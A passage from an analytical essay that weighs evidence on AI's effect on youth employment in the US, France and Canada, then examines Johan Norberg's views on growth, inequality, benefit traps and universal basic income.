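By 2026 there was enough data to look for the effect in actual jobs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. It followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month, and sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do.

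They found no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment in these firms rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed group. Both figures probably overstate growth in the wider economy, because the sample includes only firms that survived the whole period, and employment in those firms grew faster than in national statistics.

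Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Nothing comparable happened to experienced workers in the same occupations.

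Norberg could find some support even here. The exposed occupations employed 57 per cent of this age group in 2022, so losing 11 per cent of those jobs cut the group's total employment by about 6 per cent. As he would expect, growth in other occupations made up for most of that loss. The group's total employment ended only 1.9 per cent lower, whereas employment in every older age group grew.

Several details point towards AI. The declines are largest where people use it to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks themselves. Brynjolfsson and colleagues took this distinction from records of how people use Anthropic's model Claude. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked.

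Education is the main problem for this reading. Young workers' employment growth differs by about 18 percentage points between the most and least exposed groups. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the difference to 9 points, which is hard to distinguish from chance. A weak job market for graduates in general would produce the same result. But AI may hurt young workers by taking over what graduates learn, in which case the adjustment hides part of a real effect. Employment in exposed and less exposed occupations had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues present the pattern as an early warning and do not claim that AI caused it.

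French data show a similar split between hiring and employment. *Generative AI*, a post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the Banque de France, the French central bank, combines administrative hiring records with a survey of how firms use AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports that permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 were 28 per cent lower in March 2026 than in November 2022 in the most exposed occupations, which include translators, journalists and financial analysts. In the least exposed, they were 7.5 per cent lower. That amounts to about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year.

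But young people's departures from permanent jobs also fell, by 23 per cent in exposed occupations and 6 per cent in the least exposed ones. A firm that hires fewer people and loses fewer people can stay the same size, and Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and the rest. The drop in departures could even have caused the drop in hiring, because firms have fewer vacancies to fill when fewer people leave.

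Statistics Canada examined labour force surveys from January 2006 to August 2026 and found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased departures, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Among employees aged 15 to 29, the hiring rate in jobs with low exposure to AI fell from 4 per cent in the six months before ChatGPT to 3.3 per cent in the six months before August 2026. In the jobs AI could most easily replace, it fell from 3.2 to 3 per cent. If AI were the main cause, the rate should have fallen more in the second group.

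Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, told the Canadian Press that tariffs, immigration and rapid population growth make AI's effect hard to isolate. Hiring in coding-intensive jobs fell from 2.5 to 1.9 per cent, but it had exceeded 5 per cent around 2020 and 2021. Mehdi suspects that firms hired too many people during the pandemic.

The Canadian categories are broad enough to hide a smaller effect. An age range of 15 to 29 mixes graduates with teenagers in weekend jobs, and the group most open to replacement includes shop assistants as well as accountants. An earlier study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), shows a hint of the American pattern. Coding jobs grew about as fast as other jobs up to December 2025, but the gains went mainly to people aged 30 to 49, while the number of coders under 30 stagnated. The Bank of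 Canada has also found that unemployed people have more trouble getting work in highly exposed occupations than they used to, although workers in those occupations lose or leave their jobs at about the same rate as others.

It may also be too early for large effects. Mehdi and Frenette report that 12 per cent of Canadian businesses used AI to produce goods or services in 2024–25, and that about 6 per cent of those had cut staff because of it, which is less than 1 per cent of all Canadian businesses. DG Trésor, the economics department of the French finance ministry, concludes that nobody can yet determine the total effect on employment, and warns that some firms use AI as an excuse for redundancies they wanted to make anyway.

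Lower hiring can do harm that takes years to show up in employment totals. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found employment growing among experienced workers in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and from mentors. Those workers learned it in junior jobs. A firm that gives its junior work to AI saves money now but will have fewer experienced people to promote in ten years, and its competitors have little reason to train workers for it.

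## Inequality, welfare and universal basic income

Norberg argues in his book that faster growth helps the poor more than equal distribution does. This general argument also applies to taxing the gains from AI and sharing them out, an obvious remedy if AI makes firms richer while they hire fewer beginners.

### Growth against equal shares

According to Carliner, Norberg believes that a policy which evens out incomes but slows growth will leave the people at the bottom worse off within a few years. His evidence comes largely from poor countries. In the first chapter, Norberg reports that extreme poverty fell from 29.1 per cent of the world's population in 2000 to 8.4 per cent in 2022. He also writes that extreme poverty in Britain halved between 1820 and 1850. Those years overlap with a long period in which, according to Frey, ordinary wages hardly changed. Both can be right, because Norberg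 is describing the very poorest and Frey the typical worker, and historical estimates for both groups are rough.

For rich countries, Norberg offers a thought experiment, which SoBrief's online summary of the book quotes. Readers who care only about their own finances have to choose between two parties. One promises a new benefit of $100 a month. The other promises no benefit, only reforms that raise growth per person from 1 to 2 per cent a year. For someone who makes $3,000 a month, and whose pay rises in step with the economy, the sums work out like this:

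| Year | Monthly pay at 1% growth | Monthly pay at 2% growth | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,030 | $3,060 | $30 |
| 2 | $3,060 | $3,121 | $61 |
| 3 | $3,091 | $3,184 | $93 |
| 4 | $3,122 | $3,247 | $125 |
| 10 | $3,314 | $3,657 | $343 |
| 20 | $3,661 | $4,458 | $797 |

In the fourth year, growth starts to give the worker more than the benefit would. A worker who votes for the growth party comes out ahead overall in the sixth year, after making up for the money they went without in the first three.

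But growth takes longer to overtake the benefit for poorer people. For someone earning $1,000 a month, it does so only in the ninth year. Someone with no earnings gains nothing from growth unless the state raises benefits along with it. Norberg's example therefore works best for people with middle incomes, although his claim is about the poor.

It also assumes that pay keeps up with the economy, which a falling labour share would prevent. If wages start at 60 per cent of national income and automation cuts that share by 1 per cent a year, it falls to 59.4 per cent after one year and about 54 per cent after ten. Total wages then grow by only about 1 per cent a year in an economy growing by 2 per cent. The worker ends up with roughly what they would have earned in the slower economy, but without the $100.

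Governments can also pay a benefit and reform markets in the same year, so they don't have to choose between the two parties' programmes. They know how to send people $100 a month, but nobody knows how to reliably double a rich country's growth rate. Carliner adds that the book gives too little weight to public spending on education, healthcare, infrastructure and basic research, which raises growth.

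### Who keeps the gains from innovation

Norberg devotes a chapter to defending the richest 1 per cent. At a book forum held by the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2023), a free-market think tank in Washington, he described the market as "a system where you only get rich by enriching others". In the book, as Carliner reports, he supports this claim with the economist William Nordhaus's 2004 estimate that innovators' profits beyond a normal return on their investment come to only 2 per cent of the value they create. If an invention is worth $100 to society, the innovator's extra profit is $2, and most of the rest reaches customers as cheaper or better goods.

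Norberg also denies that great fortunes last. Of the 400 people on Forbes magazine's list of the richest Americans in 1982, only 69 (17 per cent) were still there in 2014, either in person or through their heirs. This counts against the idea of a closed dynasty, but it is weaker evidence about inequality. A family can drop off the list because its fortune grew more slowly than others, or because the children divided it, and still be enormously rich. High turnover also doesn't show how large a share of the wealth the people on the list hold at any one time.

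Nordhaus used American data from the second half of the twentieth century, when rivals could usually copy an invention or find a way round it, which pushed prices down. Something similar may happen with AI if many firms sell models of about the same quality, since competition will lower prices and users will get most of the benefit. But if a few firms control the best models and the chips to run them, they can keep much more than 2 per cent of it.

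Even if the 2 per cent holds for AI, it excludes the normal return on capital. A company that spends $100 billion on data centres and earns an ordinary 10 per cent makes $10 billion a year, none of which counts towards the 2 per cent. This is the income that grows when machines take over tasks from people. The estimate also adds up benefits across society without showing who gets them. A translator who loses her job to a cheap translation service may save money by using it, but the saving won't replace her salary. So Nordhaus gives us some reason to expect cheap AI services, but very little reason to expect that the income from owning AI will be widely spread.

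### Deaths of despair and the benefit trap

Critics of American capitalism often point to deaths from suicide, drug overdose and alcoholic liver disease, which the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton call "deaths of despair". *Living and Dying in America*, a review essay on their book, summarises their explanation as capitalism "run amok", combined with worsening economic circumstances for less educated people. This is relevant to automation because less educated people lost most when factory work disappeared.

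Norberg accepts that the deaths are a serious problem but disputes the cause. Carliner quotes him as blaming "a dysfunctional and increasingly expensive healthcare system", along with overlapping benefit programmes that are complicated and discourage work. In the interview with Gillespie, Norberg also suggested that the increase may be mostly an overdose epidemic, made worse by drug laws and unsafe drugs. But he also said that people shorten their lives when they feel worthless and unneeded.

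Carliner objects that European countries have more generous welfare and government-provided healthcare, but have seen no similar rise in deaths of despair. Deaton likewise writes in Boston Review's *How Misreading Adam Smith Helped Spawn Deaths of Despair* that no rich country except Scotland has suffered such deaths on anything like the American scale.

Norberg makes this comparison himself. He told Gillespie that globalisation happens everywhere, while the deaths are concentrated in the United States, and that Western countries with freer economies have not had the same increase. If that is right, markets in general can't be the cause, but neither can generous welfare. American healthcare remains a plausible cause, although a libertarian would be unlikely to choose the European alternative. Norberg can also answer that he objects to the design of American benefits, not their size. That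 is hard to square with the timing, since food stamps and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, date from the 1960s, decades before the deaths began to rise.

Norberg criticises the benefits themselves much more strongly. He presented PBS's *Work & Happiness* (2017), a documentary about Americans on welfare. One of them, Chris, is a divorced mother of four who has had cancer and gets help from five programmes, each with its own rules and paperwork. If she takes an entry-level job, she loses more in benefits than she earns. She estimates that she would have to go straight to earning about $60,000 a year to support her family independently. When another recipient, Monique, married the father of her youngest child, the office counted them as one household, and their combined food stamps fell from almost $900 a month to a little over $400.

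Norberg told Gillespie about an even more extreme case, a woman who calculated that a pay rise from $29,000 to $30,000 would halve her take-home income to $15,000. This is one person's calculation across four benefit systems, and few people face a drop that steep. Still, a welfare system that can turn a pay rise into a loss discourages work, whatever one thinks of redistribution. Isabel Sawhill, a left-leaning scholar who served in the Clinton administration, makes a similar complaint in the film.

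### Norberg's one answer on basic income

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to everyone, with no means test and no duty to work. It would remove the simplest form of the trap, since nobody could lose the payment by earning more. The documentary never mentions UBI, which is a little surprising because Charles Murray, whose work Norberg singles out as most relevant, defends it.

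Norberg's known view on UBI comes from a short answer he gave Gillespie in the autumn of 2023. He said a UBI would be "incredibly expensive if everybody's supposed to have it", or else it would not help the poorest as much. He thought "some sort of negative income tax" seemed a better approach. The question arose from a discussion of welfare traps, so his answer does not cover what he would favour if AI made jobs scarce.

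Under a negative income tax, the state pays people whose income falls below a certain level and gradually reduces the payment as they earn more. This is more like a UBI than it seems. According to BIEN, an international basic income network, the Brazilian senator Eduardo Suplicy once asked Milton Friedman, the economist most closely associated with the negative income tax, about basic income. Friedman called it "simply another way to introduce a negative income tax". The table shows why, using a guaranteed income of $12,000 a year and a 50 per cent rate in both schemes.

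| Earnings | UBI of $12,000, minus 50% tax on earnings | Negative income tax | Final income in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | +$12,000 − $0 | State pays $12,000 | $12,000 |
| $10,000 | +$12,000 − $5,000 | State pays $7,000 | $17,000 |
| $24,000 | +$12,000 − $12,000 | Nothing either way | $24,000 |
| $40,000 | +$12,000 − $20,000 | Person pays $8,000 | $32,000 |

In both schemes, people always keep half of any extra dollar they earn, which is what Norberg wants. The UBI looks far more expensive because the state sends $12,000 to the person earning $40,000 and then takes it back in tax. Norberg's objection to the cost therefore applies mainly to the sums passing through the treasury. The schemes would differ in substance if his negative income tax had a lower guarantee, or if he meant a wage subsidy. His remark that it "ensures or supports wages for the poorest" could describe a wage subsidy,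 which helps only people who have a job.

### Basic income as a reply to automation

Supporters of UBI often base their case on automation. In *Automation, Basic Income and Merit*, Nieswandt (2020) reduces the argument to two premises, that automation will make most human work superfluous and that society should support the workers it no longer needs. The conclusion is that some of the gains from automation should pay for a UBI. Skidelsky makes a version of this argument in Project Syndicate and adds that a basic income would give ordinary people the choice between work and leisure that the rich have always had. Another Project Syndicate article compares UBI with raising the minimum wage, which makes people's income more dependent on having a job and gives employers another reason to automate that job.

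Nieswandt rejects the first premise. She draws on Marx, but her reasoning is close to Norberg's. She imagines a shoe factory whose 100 workers make 2,000 pairs a day, until a robot halves the time each pair takes. The owner could send everyone home after four hours on full pay, dismiss half the workers, or keep them all and make 4,000 pairs. As long as the extra shoes sell at the same price, the last option is the most profitable. Competition therefore leads owners to use higher productivity to make more goods rather than to reduce work. She concedes that the owner will dismiss people if demand for shoes is already met. Her example also assumes that workers are needed for the finishing touches, so, like Norberg's argument, it depends on people still doing some of the work better than machines.

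Someone can reject the automation argument and still want a basic income. The Adam Smith Institute, a British free-market think tank, calls the idea of an economy without work "somewhat fantastical" in *Detaching the case for a basic income from post scarcity nonsense* and tries to separate the case for a basic income from it. The benefit trap, for example, is a reason for reform at any level of employment.

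Cost is the main practical obstacle to a UBI. In *Basic income* (2018), published by the Swedish economics research institute IFN, Mårten Blix estimates that paying all of Sweden's roughly 10 million inhabitants SEK 12,000 a month after tax would cost 33 per cent of GDP. That is SEK 1,440 billion a year. All public spending in 2016, including schools, hospitals and pensions, came to about 50 per cent of GDP. The net cost would be lower because a UBI would replace some existing benefits. A newspaper column that IFN cites gives Blix's figure for replacing the current system as SEK 525 billion, which is still about 12 per cent of the same GDP.

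Blix wrote in an anthology from Timbro, Norberg's former employer. His colleague Andreas Bergh also objects to basic income on principle, because the welfare state rests on the idea that people who can support themselves should. If too many people stopped working, the tax revenue that funds basic income would shrink.

An economy transformed by AI might afford more. If output doubled and the payment stayed the same, Blix's 33 per cent would become 16.5. But the money would have to come from different people, which creates a problem for Norberg's account of Sweden. He told James Pethokoukis, in *My chat (+transcript) with Johan Norberg on the case for capitalism*, that a generous universal welfare state has to tax everybody, because the rich are too few and will leave if asked to pay for it all. Sweden therefore relies on a 25 per cent value-added tax and on income tax from ordinary households.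 "The poor are loyal taxpayers", he said, since they don't move and have no tax attorneys.

That model depends on ordinary households having wages. If automation moved a large part of national income from workers to the owners of machines, the loyal taxpayers would have less income to tax, and the state would have to raise the money from the people Norberg expects to leave. If he is right about how mobile they are, a UBI would be hardest to finance in the situation its supporters most want it for.

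### What a trial can and can't measure

The fear that people would stop working is easier to test. OpenResearch, an American non-profit organisation, randomly assigned 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois to receive $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, and 2,000 others to a control group that received $50 a month. In the results published in 2024, people with the larger payment worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the control group, which is less than two full working weeks a year. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. Very few people treated the money as a replacement for a job.

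It is harder to say how recipients would respond to a permanent UBI. Nieswandt points out that participants in a trial know the payments will end, and few people would give up a job for a temporary income. A trial also barely changes the local economy. With 1,000 recipients across two states, employers didn't need to raise wages to keep their staff, and nobody's taxes went up to pay for the scheme. A national UBI would push employers to raise wages and would require higher taxes, and those taxes could reduce work further.

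The trial also took place in a normal labour market, where most people who wanted a job could find one, so it measured how much less people choose to work when they have extra money. If there were 50 jobs for every 100 people who wanted one, that choice would matter much less, because anyone who left a job would free it for somebody else. We would instead want to know whether people could live on the payment for decades, and how they fared without work when many of their neighbours had none either.

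Susskind (2023), in *Work and Meaning in the Age of AI*, similarly doubts that the link between work and happiness would survive in a world where most adults had no paid work. The evidence for it comes from societies in which a job was the normal source of status. In the Austrian village of Marienthal, three-quarters of families had nobody in work by 1932, after the flax mill closed. Researchers found growing apathy: people borrowed fewer library books, stopped going to cultural events and walked more slowly. Later studies have found that losing a job makes people unhappier than the loss of income alone can explain. But even now the link is not especially strong. In a survey of 17 rich countries, only 25 per cent of adults mentioned their occupation when asked what gave their lives meaning.

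For Susskind, the choice between a UBI and a guaranteed job depends on why people need work. If they mainly need the income, cash is enough, but if work gives them something that nothing else can, the state also has a reason to protect jobs. Norberg has said things that favour each side. "Human beings thrive on work", he says at the start of the PBS film, which later argues that a government can't give anyone the self-respect that comes from earning a living. But at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, he praised capitalism for freeing people's time and energy for culture, literature and the search for meaning. He is not known to have said which of the two would matter more if paid work ran short.
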